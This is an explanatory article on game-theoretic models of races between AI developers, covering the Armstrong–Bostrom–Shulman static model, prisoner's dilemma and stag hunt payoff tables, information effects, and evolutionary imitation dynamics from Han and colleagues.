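# How competing AI developers change strategy during a race: models with different numbers of teams and levels of disaster risk

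## What a race model contains and what it means to change strategy

An AI race model is a simplified mathematical description of competition between developers of artificial intelligence, in which going faster means taking less care. Economists, political scientists and evolutionary game theorists build such models to find out when developers give up safety for speed. The developers, here called teams, may be companies, laboratories or states. In a static model each team chooses once, while in a dynamic model a team can change its action during the race, for instance because a rival has caught up or the danger has grown.

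The mathematics of AI race models comes from work on patent races that economists began around 1980. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first well-known model of an AI race in 2016, which was static. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, let teams react to one another and imitate whoever did well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change their speed at any moment.

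### The parts of a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play a simple race with all the usual parts. In each round, both players choose Safe, which moves them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moves them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie split the prize. Players also earn points every round. Two Safe players earn 1 each and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

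At the end of the race, a winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe. If the maximum is 60 percent, a winner that played Unsafe in a third of its rounds has a 20 percent chance of losing everything. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of language models in AI races, uses the same round payoffs.

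Other models vary each part. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and each firm instead earns a stream of profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow the loser to get something too. They put the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes all. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival.

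The last part of a race model is what each team can see. The volunteers saw their opponent's previous move, earnings, accumulated risk and position. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, each firm sees the other's capability immediately; in an extension, new capability stays hidden for a fixed period before deployment. A team can react only to what it observes, so this assumption limits any adaptation that depends on the rival.

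### Equilibrium, and two small games

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each team, in which no team would gain by changing its strategy alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and a model may have several equilibria.

The volunteers' race gives a worked case if each team must choose one action and keep it throughout. Two Safe teams expect 59 points each: half the prize, plus nine rounds at 1 point. A Safe team facing an Unsafe one loses the race and collects 5.4. Its Unsafe rival stands to collect 121.6, and two Unsafe teams 68 each, but an Unsafe team keeps its total only if it escapes the setback. With a maximum risk of 30 percent, the expected payoffs (own first, rival's second, rounded) are these:

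| Maximum risk 30% | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Play Safe** | 59, 59 | 5, 85 |
| **Play Unsafe** | 85, 5 | 48, 48 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Unsafe gives a team a higher payoff whatever its rival does (85 rather than 59 if the rival plays Safe, 48 rather than 5 if the rival plays Unsafe). Both teams therefore play Unsafe and get 48 each, although they would get 59 each if both played Safe. Both playing Unsafe is the only equilibrium. Promising to play Safe would not help, because each team would gain by breaking the promise.

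Now raise the maximum risk to 60 percent and leave everything else alone:

| Maximum risk 60% | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Play Safe** | 59, 59 | 5, 49 |
| **Play Unsafe** | 49, 5 | 27, 27 |

The game is now a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each team's best reply is to match its rival, so there are two equilibria, one where both play Safe and one where both play Unsafe. Both teams prefer the Safe equilibrium, but doubt about what the other will do can keep them from it. With these numbers, a team should play Safe only if it thinks the chance that its rival will play Safe is above roughly 68 percent.

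Fernández Domingos and Han find that mutual Safe beats mutual Unsafe once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent. Mutual Safe becomes an equilibrium at about 52 percent and is the only equilibrium above 92 percent.

Writers on AI policy disagree about which of the two games describes the real race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reconstructs the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes it, while *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the dangers of superintelligence turn the race between states into a stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma". *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The two tables suggest that no single label will always fit, because the same race can be either game depending on the risk.

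The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a formula for the crossover from racing to pausing. Suppose that pausing is worth 0, winning safely is worth W, and doom is worth −D. If its rival pauses, a team will pause too when the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the team will pause when that probability exceeds 10 percent. The formula leaves out how bad it is to lose to the rival, because a team cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. Although the harm from losing doesn't affect whether a mutual pause is stable, it does affect whether a team will risk starting one, because the worse it is to be left behind, the surer a team has to be of its rival before it stops.

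The tables also treat the teams as identical. When Roussel and colleagues let one state lead the other, they find another possible case, in which the leader prefers to pause and the laggard still prefers to race.

### Who bears the loss

The setback in the volunteers' race is private, meaning that it harms only the team that took the risk. A common disaster harms every team, whoever caused it. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control over a superintelligent system as a common disaster, and they allow the harm to exceed the value of winning.

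When a disaster is a private setback, a team that never plays Unsafe can lose the race but cannot lose its earnings to an accident. When the disaster is common, a rival's accident can destroy those earnings too. Han and colleagues model the difference with a number γ between 0 and 1, the share of a Safe team's payoff that is lost when an Unsafe rival has a disaster. In their results, γ made little difference when the final prize was much larger than the income from each round, presumably because a Safe team facing an Unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little left to lose. In long races, where income along the way matters more, a higher γ led to more Unsafe play.

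With the volunteers' payoffs, if the loss is fully shared, a Safe team facing an Unsafe rival keeps its 5.4 points only if no disaster happens. An Unsafe team in its place would keep 68 points under the same condition, so Unsafe is the better reply at any risk below 100 percent, and the 92 percent threshold no longer applies.

That conclusion, however, depends on Han and colleagues leaving the payoff of two Unsafe teams unchanged, so that a second reckless team adds no danger to the first. If each Unsafe team instead brings its own independent chance of destroying both, the 92 percent threshold returns, and mutual Unsafe becomes worse than mutual Safe at a maximum risk of about 7 percent instead of 13. A team still stops being tempted to exploit a Safe rival at 52 percent. In this version, a common disaster widens the range of risks at which racing hurts both teams, but it gives neither a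 new reason to hold back first.

A shared disaster gives each team a stake in the other's caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so a firm that pauses can rely to some extent on its rival also wanting to avoid one. When a setback hurts only the team that causes it, a team has reason to care whether its rival is careful only because careful rivals are slower.

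### Four ways to change course

So far each team has kept to one action, but if teams can switch, the good outcome in the second table may no longer be stable. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60 percent, one team could play Unsafe in the first round and then copy its rival's previous action. Against a rival that always plays Safe, this team finishes half a step ahead, takes the whole prize and faces a setback risk of under 7 percent. Its expected payoff is about 103 points, compared with 59 if both teams always played Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han find that when such strategies are available, playing Safe unconditionally is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they tested.

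"Changing strategy" can mean at least four things in this literature, and the first is copying success. Han and colleagues model a population of 100 players who race in pairs. Occasionally, one player compares its average payoff over a whole race, *f*<sub>A</sub>, with another's, *f*<sub>B</sub>, and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−β(*f*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>A</sub>)</sup>). The number β measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. At β = 0, the probability of copying is 50 percent whatever the payoffs. At β = 0.1, the value in most of their examples, a player copies someone who earned 10 points more with a probability of 73 percent. Players don't look ahead. The model gives the long-run frequency of each strategy in the population.

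Changing strategy can also mean following a conditional strategy, a rule that bases a team's next action on what its rival did or on who is ahead. In the standard example, a team plays Safe in the first round and then repeats its rival's last move. If the rival played Unsafe in the first round, the team switches to Unsafe in the second. It is still following the same strategy, though an observer would say it had changed course.

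In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm chooses its speed according to the current gap and risk. Speed runs from 0 (a pause) to 1, and capability is the sum of past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that disaster happens given that it has not happened yet. This rate never falls, and may rise, as the firm gets further above the threshold. If the firm pauses there, the danger continues until the threshold catches up. The analysis focuses on strategies in which a firm considers only the two capabilities and the threshold, not how the firms got there, whereas a team that copies its rival's last move considers only the rival's conduct. Firms in this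 model also look ahead, and weigh profit now against the chance of surviving to earn more.

Finally, a team may learn about the technology itself. Fudenberg and Koh cite a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which waiting lets a team learn more before using a risky technology. Such a team can change its action because its beliefs have changed, even if its rival keeps doing the same thing.

These processes operate on different timescales. Imitation happens between races, a conditional strategy responds from round to round, speed in Fudenberg and Koh's model adjusts continuously, and learning happens as evidence arrives. Han and colleagues' model combines two timescales, since players react within a race but imitate others based only on the results of whole races.

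The number of games players play between changes of strategy can decide the outcome. Modellers usually assume that this number is large, an assumption that *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (2013) describes and then drops. In *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez tested what happens without it. They simulated a stag hunt with fixed payoffs in a population of 100 and varied only the number of games between updates. With many games, either strategy could take over, and the cooperative one needed to start with about half the population. With fewer games, it needed a larger initial share. With one game per update, the uncooperative strategy was the only stable result.

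So a finding that Unsafe play spreads by imitation does not contradict a finding that two far-sighted firms can pace each other. The models also measure risk over different periods. A 60 percent risk over a nine-round race equals a constant hazard rate of about 0.10 per round, but a team facing a hazard rate can survive three rounds and then slow down with its past profits safe, while in the volunteers' race a team that suffers a setback at the end loses everything. Imitation across finished races fits a series of product releases better than a single run at superintelligence, because it is hard to apply to a contest that happens only once.

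### Cooperation, defection and reckless acceleration

Cooperation means keeping to the safer or slower course that all teams would jointly prefer, and defection means departing from it for private gain. These terms don't always match Safe and Unsafe. When the maximum risk in the volunteers' race is 10 percent, two Unsafe teams expect about 61 points each and two Safe teams 59. The teams have no joint preference for a safer course in that case, so a team that plays Unsafe is not defecting. Han and colleagues also find a range of low risks, which they call the innovation zone, where fast, unsafe development leaves the teams better off on average.

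Reckless acceleration occurs when all teams develop at high speed even though each would be better off if all slowed down. In both payoff tables, this is the cell where both teams play Unsafe, but they reach it for different reasons. At 30 percent, each team races because racing is better for it whatever the other does, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty, would stop it. At 60 percent, each races because it expects the other to, and reliable assurance that the other won't race would be enough to stop it. In Fudenberg and Koh's continuous counterpart of the second case, racing (development at maximum speed) and pacing (holding capability to the speed at which safety advances) are both equilibria over a middle range of risk, and both firms prefer pacing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a harsher version, in which firms in a large enough market race towards AGI even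 though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

"Better off" in these definitions refers to the teams' own payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit to the two firms, and Han and colleagues measure social welfare as the players' average payoff. A race that doesn't count as reckless acceleration can therefore still leave everyone outside it worse off.

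## Choosing once: the static model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far teams would cut precautions to be the first to build a very powerful AI, if each team set its level of safety once and an unsafe AI brought disaster on everyone. Later work starts from this static model. The paper appeared in October 2013 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and in a journal in 2016.

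### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by being slightly less careful. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution makes up only a tenth of the gap in skill between the weakest and strongest teams.

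The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' safety levels don't directly affect the danger, because only the winner builds an AI. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

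The model gives disaster a value of 0, but because only the relative sizes of the payoffs matter, a low enmity can represent a disaster that is worse than winning is good. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless present allowing for such disasters as an advance of their own version. If a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a disaster −*C*, the matching enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*). A state that gets nothing from a rival's victory (*W* = 1) and thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good therefore has an enmity of 0.1.

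Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium under three assumptions about information. With public information, every team knows all the teams' capabilities. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With no information, teams don't know even their own. Armstrong and colleagues argue that AI researchers were close to this last position at the time, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which routes led to it.

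### How the runner-up sets the leader's safety

Suppose that capabilities are public and the leader's capability exceeds the next team's by Δ. If the leader picks safety *s*, the next team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level at least slightly below *s* − Δ.

If the laggard does this, its AI works with a probability just under *s* − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the laggard values that success at 1 − *e*, so it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays when

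*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/*e* without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. It has no reason to be less safe, because that would raise the risk of disaster without improving its chance of winning. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

For example, suppose the two teams' capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 and the enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by the enmity, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which would give it a payoff just under 0.5, compared with 0.4 from losing. When the leader chooses 0.6, the laggard's payoff is 0.3 whether it wins or loses. With the same capability gap and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only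 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

In this equilibrium, the laggard's safety level is 1 − *e* times the leader's. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) confirm this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where they recover the 2013 model as a special case of their own. With an enmity of 1, the laggard takes no precautions. It still loses, because the leader takes just enough risk to match its score and the model breaks ties in favor of the more capable team. The laggard's recklessness therefore does harm by forcing the leader to be less safe, not by causing an accident directly.

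### Two teams and five

If enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the gap between the top two teams can't exceed 1, so the leader's safety level equals the gap, and its average safety equals the average gap. When *n* capabilities fall at random in this range, they divide it into *n* + 1 stretches with an average length of 1/(*n* + 1), and the gap between the top two teams is one of these stretches. The average risk of disaster is therefore 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), which is 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five.

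The paper's own formula agrees. When μ is no larger than *e*, it gives the risk as

1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)),

and setting μ and *e* to 1 returns the same two fractions. When μ is larger than *e*, some leads are bigger than the leader needs for total safety, and the excess does nothing to lower the risk. The formula then has an extra term, (μ − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ<sup>*n*</sup>), which is zero in this example.

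Only the runner-up puts pressure on the leader, so a team in fifth place doesn't affect anyone's safety. Extra teams raise the average risk because, when more teams' capabilities are drawn from the same range, the top two teams are likely to be closer together.

### When capabilities are hidden

If no team knows any capability, all of them choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so the expected gain is ε*es*/μ. But its AI also becomes less likely to work in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety. More teams mean more danger here too, but for a different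 reason than in the public case. Each team is less likely to win, so making its own AI less safe lowers its expected payoff by less.

With private information, a team of capability *x* chooses safety *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams choose the least safety, but the most capable team still wins. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3, the same as with public information.

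The paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster when μ is 1:

| | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No information** | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| **Private information** | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| **Public information** | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities, and this holds in every column. Their results don't fully support the broader claim in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Moving from private to public information makes no difference in the first two columns and lowers the risk in the other two. It raises the risk when enmity is at its maximum and skill matters more. At an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, two teams face a risk of 33 percent with private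 information and 42 percent with public information.

The difference arises because, with public information, the winner cuts corners on safety when the runner-up is close behind, whereas with private information it does so when it is weak. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. As μ grows, the chance of a close finish falls roughly as 1/μ, while the chance that every team is weak falls roughly as 1/μ<sup>*n*</sup>.

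More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Each team cuts more corners when it has more rivals, but the winner is less likely to be a weak team. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent when μ is 1, and lowers it from 3.0 to 1.3 percent when μ is 5. The risk is the same for two teams and five at a μ of about 3.8, so adding teams helps only where skill matters most and the risk is already small. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They don't advise splitting teams up, because that would lower the risk only if the new teams forgot what they knew about each other's capabilities. Gan (2026), using a different kind of model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them.

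### Enmity and the weight of skill

Lower enmity and a higher μ (the weight of skill) both reduce the risk in all three information cases, except where it is already zero. With public information or no information, the formulas depend only on the ratio μ/*e*, so halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling μ. As μ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

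Enmity is easier to change than μ, which the technology largely fixes. For μ, Armstrong and colleagues suggest only steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking gains little. They argue that trust between groups, shared discoveries, joint projects and common aims can reduce enmity.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack calculate the effect of one such measure, a windfall clause. Every team promises to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The losers mind losing less because part of the prize goes to something they also value. If the winner gives away half, and the teams regard money spent on those causes as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to an effective 0.56. With two teams, public information and μ = 1, the average risk falls from 67 to 45 percent. The calculation assumes that the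 winner keeps its promise, and Bova and colleagues concede that a team with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption for a race between two states. A state that leads by *d* points of score wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*md*</sup>), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

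Luck makes the race safer, because a state gains less by cutting precautions when a better score may not win. Luck also weakens the case for secrecy. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. Teams are still safest when they know nothing, but a policy could use this finding only if teams could be kept ignorant of their own abilities. In the dynamic model of Fudenberg and Koh, openness about capabilities makes restraint easier to sustain.

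Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests before one of them succeeded. With no information, an enmity of 1 and equal weight on the winner's and loser's precautions, each state chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless that level was already at the maximum. Each state's precautions slow it down as much as before, but when it wins, they now reduce the risk by only half as much.

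In the 2013 model with public information, two equally capable teams take no precautions at all, even if their enmity is tiny, because each can always win by being very slightly less safe than the other. Roussel and colleagues allow for some luck and offer only two options, a pause or a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If a state gets nothing from a rival's victory and luck has the lower of the two levels of influence they illustrate, their formulas imply that two equal states can sustain a mutual pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. Choosing only once is therefore not enough to make equal teams abandon all precautions. The smallest lead must also be enough to win, and teams must be able to reduce their precautions by very small amounts.

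### Accelerating as a choice between two courses

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also use two options. Their model, built at the American policy research organisation RAND, has two identical countries that each choose between Baseline development and Accelerated development, which is faster and puts less effort into reducing risk. One country is certain to reach AGI first, and it gets *A* while the other gets *B*. If both choose the same option, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the Baseline country is first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents catastrophic risks such as loss of control, misuse or war.

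A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, for an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds *c*, and a coordination game like the stag hunt above if *c* is larger.

With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, the gain from accelerating alone is 20 points. A cost of 10 therefore gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 30 a coordination game:

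| Expected payoffs | Cost *c* = 10 | Cost *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither accelerates** | 60 each | 60 each |
| **One accelerates** | 70 for it, 30 for its rival | 50 for it, 10 for its rival |
| **Both accelerate** | 50 each | 30 each |

It is an equilibrium for both countries to accelerate, however large the cost. Once one country has accelerated, both face the full cost, so the other can improve its chance of being first without adding to the danger. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country is as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among the things a later model might change.

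Suppose instead that a second accelerating country adds a further cost of its own. If that extra cost is above 20 points in the example, a country no longer wants to accelerate if its rival does. If *c* is also above 20, the only equilibrium is for neither to accelerate. If *c* is below 20, the game is chicken, where each country wants to accelerate only if the other doesn't. Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic for AGI because their version would require, for instance, that acceleration benefit everyone. But if two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, the game can be chicken without such conditions.

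No one has measured *A*, *B*, *c* or *x*, so the mathematics doesn't determine which game the United States and China are playing. The countries' beliefs about these values matter too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides assess the risks and benefits alike, but if one side believes that *c* is 10 and the other that it is 30, only one of them sees a prisoner's dilemma.

### Response, catching up, pausing and punishment

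Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might reach their equilibrium over time. Each team lowers its safety a little and the others respond, creating a "ratchet effect" that reduces every team's safety. But their equations model only the final equilibrium. They mention a dynamic process in a footnote as a possible refinement, and in the abstract of the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) make the practical lessons conditional on the results holding in "more realistic models and analysis".

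A leader that chooses only once must cut precautions in advance in case a rival does too. If it could watch the rival and speed up in time, it could stay careful until the rival cut precautions. Whether this helps depends on how soon the leader would notice and how quickly it could react.

A team in the 2013 model also cannot catch up in capability. Chance fixes each team's capability at the start, and cutting precautions raises a team's score but not its capability. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of races for risky technologies, illustrates what this leaves out. In that model, when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader.

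The race itself can also change, as Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a weapon. The researchers describe this as the race becoming more decisive, which should make teams less careful, but a model with a single choice has to use one value of *m* throughout.

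The static model also cannot represent a pause. A team can choose a high safety level, but it cannot stop while the danger is great and start again when safety research has caught up. Roussel and colleagues also have states choose once, but they expect that in a dynamic version a state would pause until it gained less from further safety than from getting ahead of its rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, adds risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

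Abraham and colleagues also analyze a repeated game, in which countries can punish each other for accelerating. If AGI doesn't arrive in a round, which happens with probability *p*, the countries choose again. Both start with Baseline, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Ignoring any income before AGI arrives, a country in the example above keeps to Baseline if *c* is greater than 20(1 − *p*). When AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the cost needed to sustain restraint falls from 20 points to 2. A cost of 10, which made the single game a prisoner's dilemma, is therefore more than enough to sustain restraint in the repeated game.

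Income earned before AGI can undo this. If accelerating earns a country one extra point per round, whatever its rival does, the necessary cost goes back up to 11. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known final round would also prevent cooperation, because nobody could punish a country for accelerating in that round, and the same reasoning then applies to each round before it. Punishment also depends on each country detecting when the other accelerates.

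Even in this version, accelerating in one round gives a country no head start in the next, because *p* and *x* stay the same in every round. Its rival can therefore punish it without starting from behind. If acceleration built up a lasting lead, the threat of punishment would weaken with every round that the cheating went unnoticed.

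## Copying what works: safe and unsafe strategies in evolving populations

In the race model of Han and colleagues, teams race in pairs and learn by imitating others that earned more, whereas in a static model each team works out its best choice in advance. The method comes from evolutionary game theory, which *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) traces to a 1973 analysis of contests between animals. A strategy's payoff depends on how common the other strategies are, so an unsafe strategy can do well among careful teams and badly once every team uses it.

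### The race and its payoffs

A race takes *W* steps. In each round, a Safe team pays a cost *c* and completes one step, while an Unsafe team pays nothing and completes *s* steps (*s* > 1). The two teams also split an income *b* from products they sell along the way, in proportion to their speeds. The first team to complete all *W* steps wins a prize *B*, and teams that finish together share it.

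In their main examples, Han and colleagues set *b* to 4, *c* to 1 and *s* to 1.5. If nobody detects unsafe work, the round payoffs match those in the volunteers' race: 1 point each for two Safe teams, 2 each for two Unsafe teams, and, in a mixed pair, 2.4 for the Unsafe team and 0.6 for the Safe one. Only the risk of an accident can therefore make caution worthwhile.

An accident sets back only the team that has it. Its probability is again a maximum, here called *p*, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the team played Unsafe. The model also includes a simple form of regulation, in which a team that plays Unsafe has a fixed chance of being caught in each round. A team that is caught earns nothing in that round, and a Safe rival takes the whole income. But the caught team keeps its progress and can still win the prize.

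A team may be Always Safe, Always Unsafe or Conditionally Safe. A Conditionally Safe team starts with Safe and then copies its rival's last move.

Han and colleagues measure success by the average payoff per round, which makes the prize worth more to a team that finishes early. Two Safe teams need *W* rounds, so the prize adds *B*/(2*W*) to each team's average. Two Unsafe teams need only *W*/*s* rounds, so the prize adds *sB*/(2*W*). An Unsafe team that races an Always Safe one wins the whole prize, worth *sB*/*W* per round. They multiply everything an Always Unsafe team earns by 1 − *p* to allow for the setback.

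### Where safety pays and where it spreads

In this model, a race is short if the prize per round is much larger than the income per round. For example, a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds is worth 100 points per round, while the income is only 4. In a short race, the income and the cost of safety hardly affect the outcome, so the algebra can omit them.

A population in which every team is Safe does better than one in which every team is Unsafe when

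*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p*) × *sB*/(2*W*), which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

This is the joint threshold. It doesn't settle whether safety will spread, because a Safe team also meets Unsafe rivals. In a large population, the strategy that prevails in the long run is the one that earns more when half the teams use each. Safe and Unsafe rivals are then equally likely, and Safe earns more when

*B*/(2*W*) + 0 > (1 − *p*) × (*sB*/*W* + *sB*/(2*W*)), which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

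The 3 in this imitation threshold comes from how the prize is divided. An Unsafe team that escapes the setback wins the whole prize against a Safe rival and half of it against an Unsafe one. A Safe team wins half against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one.

With *s* = 1.5, the joint threshold is a disaster risk of 0.33 and the imitation threshold is 0.78. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and leaves the teams better off. In what Han and colleagues call the compliance zone, above 0.78, safe development spreads and is also better for all. In the dilemma zone, between the two thresholds, unsafe development spreads although every team would earn more if all were safe. They argue that a short race needs regulation only in the dilemma zone.

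The dilemma zone has a width of 2/(3*s*), so it narrows as the speed advantage grows. If Unsafe teams are three times as fast as Safe ones, it covers disaster risks from 67 to 89 percent. A greater speed advantage gives each team more reason to choose Unsafe, but it also means the prize comes sooner if they all do, which makes a higher risk worth taking.

That benefit exists only because the model counts payoffs per round. If teams cared about their total from a single race, two Unsafe teams would split the same prize as two Safe ones but also risk disaster. With a large prize, all-Safe would then be better at almost any risk, the innovation zone would almost disappear, and the imitation threshold would be 67 percent at any speed. Scores in the volunteers' race are totals, so mutual Safe is better there once the risk reaches 13 percent, rather than 33 percent. Counting per round suits a company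 that starts on its next product as soon as it ships the last one, but it suits a single race to AGI only if arriving early is valuable in itself.

### How unsafe development takes over

At a risk of 60 percent, in the middle of the dilemma zone, the short race without detection gives these average payoffs per round:

| Team's own payoff, *p* = 60% | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
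|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

Suppose that 99 of 100 teams are Always Safe and one tries Unsafe. The Unsafe team earns 61 points per round, while the others average a little over 50. With the strength of imitation at β = 0.1, a Safe team that compares itself with the Unsafe team copies it with a probability of 74 percent. As Unsafe spreads, everyone's earnings fall, but a Safe team always earns less than an Unsafe one. Eventually all 100 teams are Unsafe and earn 31 each, 40 percent less than they started with, although each team that switched copied one that was doing better. The population is then unlikely to return to Safe, because a team that switched back would earn 0.6, and an Unsafe team would copy it with a probability of under 5 percent.

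At this risk the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but once the risk passes 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 67 percent, a lone Unsafe team earns less than its Safe rivals, and the race becomes a stag hunt. Han and colleagues still count the range from 67 to 78 percent as part of the dilemma zone because of how they define the long run. In their model, teams occasionally pick a strategy at random, and a newcomer's strategy may spread by luck even while it earns less. At a risk of 70 percent, starting from one team, Unsafe needs to reach only about 19 teams in 100 before it earns more than Safe, whereas Safe would need to reach about 81 before it earns more than Unsafe.

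However, the population can take a very long time to reach its long-run state. At 70 percent, the model's formula gives a lone Unsafe newcomer roughly one chance in 1,100 of taking over a Safe population. If teams respond ten times as strongly to payoffs, the chance is effectively zero. In the top quarter of the dilemma zone, then, an industry that starts out safe could stay safe for any period of practical interest, and one that starts out unsafe would stay unsafe.

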